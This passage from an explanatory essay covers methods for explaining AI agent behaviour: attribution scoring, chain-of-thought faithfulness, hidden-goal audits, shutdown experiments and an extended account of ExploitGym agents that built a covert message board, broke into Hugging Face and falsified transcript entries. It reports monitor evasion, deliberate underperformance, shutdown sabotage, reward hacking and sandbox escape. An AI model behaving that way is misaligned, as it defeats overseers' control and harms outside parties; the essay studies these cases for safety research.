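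An action can be explained by the system's context, its goals or what its training rewarded, and each explanation needs different evidence. An engineer can study the context by changing it and replaying the run. To study the goals, she can read the system's written reasoning and, if she has access to the weights, examine the network's activations, though the two may conflict. To find out what training rewarded, she needs the training data or a large number of tests. A company that rents its model can investigate the context fairly well but can hardly investigate what training rewarded.

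### Scoring what was in the context

Qian and colleagues call their method for the first question agentic attribution. It divides the run into components, each of which is one message, memory lookup, tool call, tool result or piece of reasoning. The model then receives only the first component, and the program calculates how likely the recorded action would be as its next output. The program adds the second component and calculates again, and so on to the end of the run. If a is the action and C₁ to Cᵢ are the first i components, then

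ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

The gain gᵢ is component i's score. Qian and colleagues give no figures for the refund, so the numbers here are invented:

| Component added | Probability of a refund | ψ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The shop's instructions | 0.001 | −6.91 | |
| 2. The customer's question | 0.002 | −6.21 | 0.69 |
| 3. Memory of an earlier refund | 0.20 | −1.61 | 4.61 |
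| 4. Order record showing a delay | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.22 |
| 5. Reasoning text | 0.90 | −0.11 | 1.28 |

The memory gets the highest score because it made the refund a hundred times as likely. The reasoning text raised the probability by 65 percentage points, compared with the memory's 20, but it scores lower because the score is logarithmic and so depends on ratios. The first component has no gain because there is no earlier component to compare it with.

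The second stage scores the sentences inside a high-scoring component. "Drop" measures how much the log-probability of the action falls when the program removes the sentence. "Hold" compares the log-probability given that sentence alone with the log-probability given everything up to that point. The score is their sum. Suppose the memory record has three sentences, again with invented numbers:

| Sentence | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Drop | Hold | Score |
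|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A customer asked about a late parcel." | 0.18 | 0.001 | 0.11 | −5.30 | −5.19 |
| "The assistant issued a refund." | 0.01 | 0.02 | 3.00 | −2.30 | 0.69 |
| "The customer gave the top rating." | 0.04 | 0.004 | 1.61 | −3.91 | −2.30 |

The sentence about the refund comes first. Hold is the weaker half of the score, because a model in use never receives a single sentence from its memory without instructions or a question.

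The method can mislead when two components contain the same information. Suppose the memory returned two records of well-rated refunds, and either would have been enough. The first raises the probability of a refund from 0.002 to 0.20 and gets a score of 4.61. The second raises it only to 0.21 and gets a score of 0.05. If the order were reversed, the other record would get nearly all the credit. If an engineer trusted the scores and deleted the first record, the probability of a refund would still be about 0.20.

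The sentence scores don't reveal this mistake, because the program calculates them from only the part of the run up to the component it is examining. When it removes a sentence from the first record, the second record isn't there yet, so the sentence looks indispensable. To find redundant causes like these, as with two heads that copy the same date, the engineer has to remove both records together.

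Scoring the exact text of the action also distorts the results. A refund call has to include the order number. If the number has four digits, the model has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it before it appears in the run, but can easily copy it afterwards. The component that first mentions the number therefore gains about 9.2, twice as much as the memory, even if it had no influence on the decision to give a refund. Qian and colleagues suggest that a measure of similarity in meaning could replace the probability of the exact words, but they did not test one. The figures in the tables above avoid the problem because they cover only the choice of the refund tool.

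### How well the scores did when tested

Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight runs of one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They wrote seven of the scenarios themselves and took the eighth from GAIA, a collection of web-search questions. The model behaved well in four runs and undesirably in the other four. In one, a financial assistant told to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. An earlier message, in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had helped him earn $800, scored highest. In another, an assistant failed to find a report, wrote a training manual anyway, and claimed to have used "alternative sources". The user's own request scored high and had described the report's findings in detail, which gave an inspector good reason to doubt the assistant's account of its sources.

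For the numerical test, five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and a sentence counted as correct only if all five had marked it. The method's top sentence was correct in 94% of cases, compared with 81% for removing one sentence at a time. The exact figures, 0.9375 and 0.8125, are consistent with 15 and 13 correct answers out of 16, so the difference may be two answers.

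The annotators judged what looked influential to a reader, so by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument the 94% mostly measures plausibility. If a model had reacted to a detail no reader would suspect, the annotators would have marked the wrong sentence and a faithful method would have scored lower. The numerical test also covered only the choice of sentences within components the first stage had already picked. A better test would delete the memory record, replay the run many times and count the refunds.

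### Planted hints and the reasons a model writes down

If the reasoning text in a trace were reliable, an engineer could read the reason there and skip the scoring. Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

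In 2025, Chen and colleagues (not the group that built TraceElephant) ran a well-known test of whether models mention the hints that change their answers, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the results. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that included it, so a long explanation is not necessarily complete. When training rewarded the models for exploiting hints, they used them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

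Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that contained one. Models mentioned the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. They mentioned hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. Young infers that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. A simpler explanation is that reasoning text is much longer and repeats more of the question. Either way, a shop that logs only its replies to customers would lose most of these acknowledgements.

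The percentages also depend on what counts as a mention. Young reports that three automatic methods of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider answer B more carefully, find real reasons for B and write them down. Its text would describe the reasoning that led to the answer but omit what prompted that reasoning. The objection is fair if the question is whether the text describes the steps. But the shop's manager needs to know about the memory record that started them, so an account that omits the record is incomplete for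 her purpose.

If a manager later asks the assistant why it issued the refund, its explanation is even weaker evidence, because the model writes it after the decision. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) ranked the words of a question by their influence on a model's answer and by their influence on its later explanation, then compared the two rankings. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of common-sense questions, the average rank correlation was 0.18 when they measured influence by hiding words and 0.42 when they used gradients. Further training brought the explanations closer to the answers, but only on the measure used in that training. The correlation was about the same for right and wrong answers, so a correct answer doesn't make the explanation more trustworthy.

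### Monitorability and GPT-6 Astra

An incomplete chain of thought can still help someone catch misbehaviour, since it may omit a model's reasons but reveal what the model is doing. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect a particular kind of behaviour. Young cites work that argues for relying on monitorability, the weaker property, and other work in which models seemed faithful but were hard to monitor because they omitted key factors.

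OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that monitorability is lower in GPT-6 Astra than in the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its own chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes get past the monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, the technical report that accompanied the release, as calling the decrease "substantial".

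OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behaviour. The lower count is less reassuring if the monitor relied on the chain of thought, because a model that writes down less incriminating information would receive fewer flags for the same conduct. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

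If the assistant wrote in its reasoning text that a refund would earn a better rating, the shop's engineer has a strong lead, but she can't rule out ratings as a reason just because the text doesn't mention them.

### Audits of models with hidden goals

A model may also have a goal that it does not state. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover one. They trained a model with a hidden objective and gave it to four teams who did not know what the objective was. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found it. The fourth team, which could only send the model text and read its replies, did not find it.

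The objective concerned reward models, which are networks that score a model's answers during training in place of human raters. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training and reports a version of it repeated on Llama 3.3 70B. Training began with documents, written for the experiment, that described 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for needless decimal places or for film recommendations. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting most of these flaws, and a last stage taught it to conceal the objective.

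The concealment worked. Automated questioning easily got the replicated model to talk about reward-model flaws before the last stage, but almost never did afterwards. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that was active when the model added decimals, recommended a film or urged people to vote, and also when it read the documents about the flaws. Such a feature could help an auditor trace a set of odd habits to their common source. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't. In the original Llama, the same feature was active mainly on chemistry and other technical text, so its label alone would have been little help.

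Anthropic later gave the 2025 audit to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and that agents often failed because they fixed on an early guess. Running many agents and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Tools for inspecting the network and searching the training data were key to success. Anthropic had used this audit while developing the agents, so they may do worse on a new case.

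One hidden goal is a small sample. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses per attempt, and one correct guess was enough:

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
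|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper model that writes many raw texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a helper that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper that writes the opening words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a change to internal values meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools in this test did not examine the network's internals, which seems to contradict the earlier audit. The results depended heavily on how the target had learned its behaviour. When researchers had trained it on documents describing the behaviour and taught it concealment by the milder of two methods, tools that read or changed internal values raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. These tools made almost no difference with targets trained on example conversations. The 2025 model had also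 learned from documents, which may have made it easier to expose.

Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use. Sometimes the investigator neglected the tool, sometimes it could not separate the signal from the noise, and sometimes it did not turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A company that buys a better inspection tool therefore still needs someone who can interpret the output.

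In another test at Anthropic, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and included two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. Using these, a human auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours, but the agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent's summaries of individual conversations had nearly always noted the sabotage, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it. This was an easy case because the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behavior, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

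In all these audits, someone had implanted the goal and could check the auditors' answers against it. An ordinary commercial model has no known answer to check against, and implanted behaviours may not resemble those that arise by accident. If an auditor reported that the shop's assistant pursues ratings, she would need some other way to check the claim.

### Changing the situation to separate motives

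One way to check is to find a situation in which two possible motives would lead to different actions. Researchers did this after Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged their own shutdown. The models were partway through a series of maths problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. Some then disabled the shutdown script. They might have been trying to preserve themselves, or only to finish the maths.

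Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a 2025 investigation with Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment. The researchers ran 1,000 trials of each version and counted how often the model went straight on to the next problem and so accepted the shutdown:

| Situation | Accepted shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say to allow shutdown | 84% |
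| Instructions say that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the maths is finished, with no clarified instructions | 100% |

The last two rows separate the motives best. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more when the threat was greater, and after the maths as well as during it, whereas a model that was only trying to finish its task had no reason to resist in either case. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini gave the same results in the last three versions, with 500 trials each.

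Google DeepMind counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including looking through the files or trying to submit the answers early. The 7% in the first row therefore does not mean that the model resisted the shutdown in the other 93% of trials. The 100% figures also have a margin of error, since the true refusal rate could still be as high as 0.3% after 1,000 trials without a refusal.

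The model may also have suspected it was being tested. In the version where the instructions asked it to allow shutdown, 89% of the non-compliant runs contained reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Google DeepMind therefore doesn't claim to have ruled out self-preservation. It concludes that behaviour in this environment depends too much on the wording of the instructions to provide much evidence for such a motive.

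Palisade's follow-up, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. The wording again made a large difference, but clearer instructions did not eliminate the resistance. In Google DeepMind's tests, Palisade's instructions worked less well than DeepMind's own. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, even though developers normally put their most important rules there.

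A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that "ambiguity" was the wrong diagnosis. A model may work out that a shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal, resist for that reason, and still obey an explicit order. The order would then have overridden the reasoning without removing it, and developers can't write an order against every harmful shortcut in advance. Another commenter replied that a wish to finish this particular task is enough to explain the results. Both accounts fit all five rows of the table. To tell them apart, researchers would need situations in which avoiding shutdown helps with some distant goal and no instruction covers the case.

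Later evidence fits the explanation from instructions less well. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz ran experiments in which models protected other models from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had previously worked well with the other model. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task. That removes one innocent explanation but doesn't show that the models acted out of loyalty. The record of good relations may have suggested what the model was supposed to do.

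Hints of that kind are a common problem. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* draws on more than 20 test environments and warns that conflicting orders and unintended nudges can produce behaviour that looks interesting but comes from the test itself. *Why did my model do that?*, an investigation of several such cases, found that changing the prompt or the environment was by far the best way to check a suspected motive. But one edit can change several things. If the engineer deletes the memory record about the refund, she removes both the rating and the example of a refund, so she won't know which mattered.

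### Whether "motive" is the right word

Some researchers object to this whole vocabulary. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming AI with the attempts to teach language to apes that began in the 1960s, and criticises mental terms that the evidence doesn't justify. It argues that the risks from AI are serious enough to require stricter methods. An experimenter who uses a word such as "scheming" may stop looking for more ordinary explanations, such as a confusing instruction.

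Some evidence also suggests that a model may have no settled motive to find. In one environment in *Why did my model do that?*, a model called Kimi K2 Thinking could read a file that contained a secret number. The model called reading the file legitimate 80% of the time when researchers continued the run and asked about its own conduct, but 0% of the time when they presented the same run as someone else's. *Why did my model do that?* calls this rationalisation. A reader replied that this assumes too much, because the model simply computed different answers in different contexts, and perhaps there was no fixed fact about its motive in either case.

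The best reply to the objection is that a motive is worth naming if it predicts what the system will do in untried situations and a list of its past actions does not. The hidden objective in the replicated model passes this test. Sheshadri and colleagues left five of the reward-model flaws out of the later training, and the model exploited those as well. "It does whatever it believes reward models prefer" would have predicted that, but a list of the habits it had practised would not. When they tried a simpler kind of training, in which the model only imitated high-scoring answers, the habits did not carry over to the five new flaws, so the word "objective" would have added little to a description of that second model. A survival motive also fails the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it predicted resistance after the maths was finished and there was none.

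The engineer can apply this test to the refund. One hypothesis is that the assistant pursues high ratings, and another is that it copies whatever action it finds in its memory. She writes down what each predicts before she runs anything. The results here are invented:

| Situation | If it pursues ratings | If it copies past actions | Refunds in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of a refund with the top rating | Refund | Refund | 18 |
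| Memory of a refund with the lowest rating | No refund | Refund | 2 |
| No memory, but instructions mention that customers rate every chat | Refund | No refund | 13 |
| No memory and no mention of ratings | No refund | No refund | 0 |

The ratings hypothesis predicts the pattern in all four situations, while the copying hypothesis fails in the second and third. The engineer can now tell the manager that deleting the memory record won't be enough, because any mention of ratings may lead to more refunds. She has no grounds for saying that the assistant wanted to be liked, or that it would pursue ratings by other means, such as promising an early delivery. She could test the second claim by giving the assistant a case with a late parcel, a mention of ratings and no refund tool.

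## The investigation of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face was much more serious than the shop's refund, and investigators had to explain what the AI agents did, and why, almost entirely from records. OpenAI had cut off access to the model that did most of the damage, so they could not change the situation and run it again, as the shop's engineer could to test her guess about the refund.

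### The incident

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. On 8 July some of them found they could leave notes in a shared store of software packages, and about 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board. About 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's own account, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were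 probably responsible.

### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

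The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, made up more than 70,000 distinct messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each of which recorded one agent's run, including its full chain of thought. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was two million, a person reading 300 tokens a minute for eight hours a day would need about 50 years to read them all.

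The investigators had AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They ran twelve sweeps over the transcripts, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to alert a person. In each sweep the model listed relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. The investigators then read a small selection themselves. The model's analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, and the computing would have cost about $400,000 if OpenAI had charged for it.

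On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators traced only three of these to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

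For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from that week that mentioned the board. The larger set changed some of the investigators' conclusions. They learned that agents had falsified parts of their own records, and that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of some project, was the name of an agent.

### Tracing messages to their authors

They repeated the test with the larger set and 100 new messages:

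| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found no author | 1 |

(Their detailed breakdown of the middle row adds up to seven, so one message probably appears twice.) Some actions were missing because a transcript ended too early. Others disappeared when an agent's machine reverted to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of the transcript and of the agent's memory. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it was seeing messages it did not remember sending.

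Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. The first claim is slightly too strong for a sample of this size. If the true share were exactly 95%, a sample of 100 would include at least 99 authors from the set about 4% of the time.

The test also does not cover messages that were no longer on the board when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the software that stored the board. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and fail, but they cannot rule out that some later attempts succeeded. A hash chain with a copy of its latest value stored elsewhere would have shown whether any messages had been deleted. Agents also used other channels, which probably carried a small minority of the traffic.

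### What happened

Hugging Face's records are the best check on this part of the story because they did not come from OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. By OpenAI's account, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion into its systems, and that its investigation had found OpenAI's server name and the same storage account. According to Hugging Face's published timeline, it cut the intruders off on 13 July. The transcripts are consistent with this, as they show agents finding around then that their stolen keys had stopped working.

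The two reports on OpenAI's side can also be compared with each other. All times are in UTC:

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First message on the main board | 8 July, about 23:00 | 8 July, 16:01 |
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, about 09:40 | 10 July, 09:41 |
| First confidential data from a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 04:40 | 11 July, 04:38 |
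| First command run on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 16:00 | 11 July, 16:07 |

The last three rows agree to within minutes. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both reports draw on OpenAI's records, and Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from the two companies' timelines. Wijk and colleagues report that the agent found two credentials, while OpenAI reports 14.

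The seven-hour gap in the first row probably arises because the two accounts define the first message differently, which can happen even with a complete log. Wijk and colleagues write that the board's founder discovered it could create folders in the package store, experimented for about seven hours, and then used a folder's name to ask other agents for help. OpenAI seems to have counted the first folder as the first message.

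Removing any one agent probably would not have prevented the attack. Another board had been running in a different part of the package store for about five hours before the main one opened. Of 533 agents that had been on the main board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. With so many agents pursuing the same ends, if OpenAI had stopped one, another would probably have taken its place, much as one attention head can stand in for another. Nobody could replay the week with one agent missing to test this.

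### Why the agents attacked

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the ExploitGym scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The best evidence is that within hours of opening the board, the agents had already worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not captured in the intended way. For agents with an impossible task, deceiving the scorer seemed the only option left. In fact, OpenAI ran no such check and would have accepted the calculated flags.

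The investigators also had an AI agent label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their chains of thought as they joined the attack, during its busiest hour for newcomers. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
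| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI agent doing the labelling had to pick one main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues warn that these two reasons were often hard to tell apart, because an agent could want records of other attempts to learn about the scorer. They had no time to check the labels in detail. The labels also depend on chains of thought, which can leave out what influenced a model's behavior.

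OpenAI, by contrast, says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and broke into Hugging Face because it might host them. The agents' downloads don't show which account is right. For example, they took a private archive of a related benchmark, which could have contained solutions as well as clues about scoring.

Researchers could separate the two motives by giving new agents the scorer's source code at the start. Agents that mainly wanted to understand the scorer would then have little reason to break into Hugging Face, while agents looking for solutions would have as much reason as before. But OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, so it was unavailable even to OpenAI's own researchers.

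The evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their task is firmer, because they said so in their written reasoning. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Such remarks rarely changed what an agent did. But one agent recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would be social engineering. A search for agents that considered alerting a person found between three and six, but none of them alerted anyone.

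### What training had rewarded

The outside inquiry's agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the only account of that comes from OpenAI. OpenAI had trained the main model to keep working on long tasks and to collaborate with other agents. After the incident, the company searched the reasoning from millions of training and test runs for similar conduct.

The investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time. The site had no function for that, so the agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time. This kind of probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model. The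 overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with another agent, rose sharply.

OpenAI suggests that agents had learned to collaborate through an official tool and carried the habit over to improvised channels. This is plausible, but researchers would have to train a copy without the rewards to show that they caused the behaviour. OpenAI reports no such experiment.

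The test also contributed. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, which is more than the 22% of tasks that no model has solved. If both figures are right, models must have solved some of the tasks in unintended ways.

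In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. This is stronger evidence than the trends in training because OpenAI changed the model's setup and measured the result. However, OpenAI does not name the model, and it changed the instructions and the software together.

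### Signals that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had records of the behaviour weeks before the attack:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Its report describes no response |
| 27 June | An alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
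| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the package store | Rebuilt the store, closed the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert about the package store | Stopped ExploitGym, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Staff had seen the message board in May and traced an alert to it in June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp its significance in early July. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also says its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

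In early July, OpenAI wiped the old message board and closed the weakness that had given agents administrator access. About a day after testing resumed, agents with the same training and the same impossible tasks were leaving messages in the new package store by a different method. The repair was in effect an unplanned experiment, and it showed that the weakness was not the root cause.

### Falsified entries, estimated times and AI readers

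In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, an agent falsified entries, misstating what it did or what came back. The agents' reasoning suggests they wanted to fool the scorer, not people. The investigators found only small, obvious tests and no attempt to falsify a whole series of actions. They argue that if an agent had progressed to falsifying a whole series, intermediate cases would probably have turned up. But their AI readers missed some known falsifications, including those of the agent that founded the board, and a skilful forgery would be harder to spot.

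OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless those systems read a different log from the one the investigators received. Agents also edited log files on their own machines, but this didn't affect the transcripts because OpenAI recorded them by a separate mechanism.

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for the actions in between. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent saw the real time, such as in a reply from a website. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 and 10:30 at step 260, they dated step 220 to 10:10. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and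 the largest error was about nine hours. The test over-represents stretches with many known times, so errors elsewhere are probably larger. At least three agents seem to have falsified an entry before the agent whose technique spread across the board, but the investigators acknowledge that the estimated times could be wrong.

Another problem is that the AI reader, GPT-5.6 Sol, also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocuous description, and the AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh. They noticed no outright lies from the model but are not confident that they would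 have caught one.

When an AI reader reports that an agent planned something, a person can check by looking up the passage, but checking a report that agents rarely tried to deceive people would require rereading everything. The first search for deception missed the falsified entries, which a later search found.

### The dispute over independence

On 28 July, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate an AI system's behaviour after an incident. The agreement with OpenAI, reached the next day, covered part of that proposal. It listed seven questions. Six were close to ones in the proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI also set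 the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the message boards in May and the events of 19 July, when agents broke into much more of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report, and cut some context about how it had trained and used the main model. It also commented on emphasis and tone. The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

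Critics objected that three people and six days were far too little for an incident of this size, and that an investigation cannot rely on a model that took part in the incident. They argued that this method would fail if models really were colluding, which is when it would matter most. Some also rejected the word "independent", because OpenAI chose the questions, could edit the answers, and can decide whether to invite the same people next time. OpenAI therefore got credit for outside scrutiny without giving up control. These critics want investigators with powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, granted by law if necessary.

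Wijk and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They took no payment apart from the free computing, and they report that OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. They say this kind of inquiry would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without AI readers. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from calling in outsiders influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims.

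The admission is candid, but readers can't tell from it which passages were affected. The critics' objection is weakest on the attack itself, because Hugging Face has its own records. It is stronger on the agents' motives, because every transcript came from OpenAI, and outsiders have only OpenAI's word that it supplied them unredacted. It is strongest on the role of training, which only OpenAI investigated.

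## What an audit trail contributes to accountability

The outsiders who examined the Hugging Face intrusion could read OpenAI's records, but they had no power to demand more records or penalise anyone. Whether such an inquiry holds a company accountable depends on what "accountable" means. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) complains that people use accountability to mean almost anything good about government, and proposes a narrower sense. An actor is accountable to a forum if the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist.

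Bovens splits this definition into seven elements, and a log helps with only some of them:

| Element | What a log contributes |
|---|---|
| A relationship between an actor and a forum | Nothing |
| An obligation on the actor | Nothing |
| Explanation and justification | Facts for the explanation, but no justification |
| The actor's conduct | Most of what the forum needs to know |
| Questions from the forum | Some of the answers, but no right to ask |
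| Judgement | Evidence, but not the standard to judge by |
| Possible consequences | Nothing |

Some scholars would leave out the last element, the possibility of consequences. Bovens keeps it because an actor who faces no possible consequence is only providing information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, can expose a fault but have to leave the penalty to others. Transparency alone also falls short of the definition, because a shop could publish every log on its website without anyone in particular having to read them.

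Bovens was writing about European public bodies, which usually have a parliament or a court of auditors above them. A private company may have no forum to answer to for a given decision until a law or a contract creates one. The company's AI agents can't replace it as the actor, because an agent can explain a decision on request but can't pay compensation or lose its job, and retraining it is a repair rather than a penalty.

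### Five properties of an auditable system

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, begin with what an auditor should be able to write down at the end of an audit. They express it as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action, c its context, ν the finding that it complied with a rule or violated it, r the party responsible, and σ the guarantee that nobody has altered the evidence. Each part of the verdict needs its own property:

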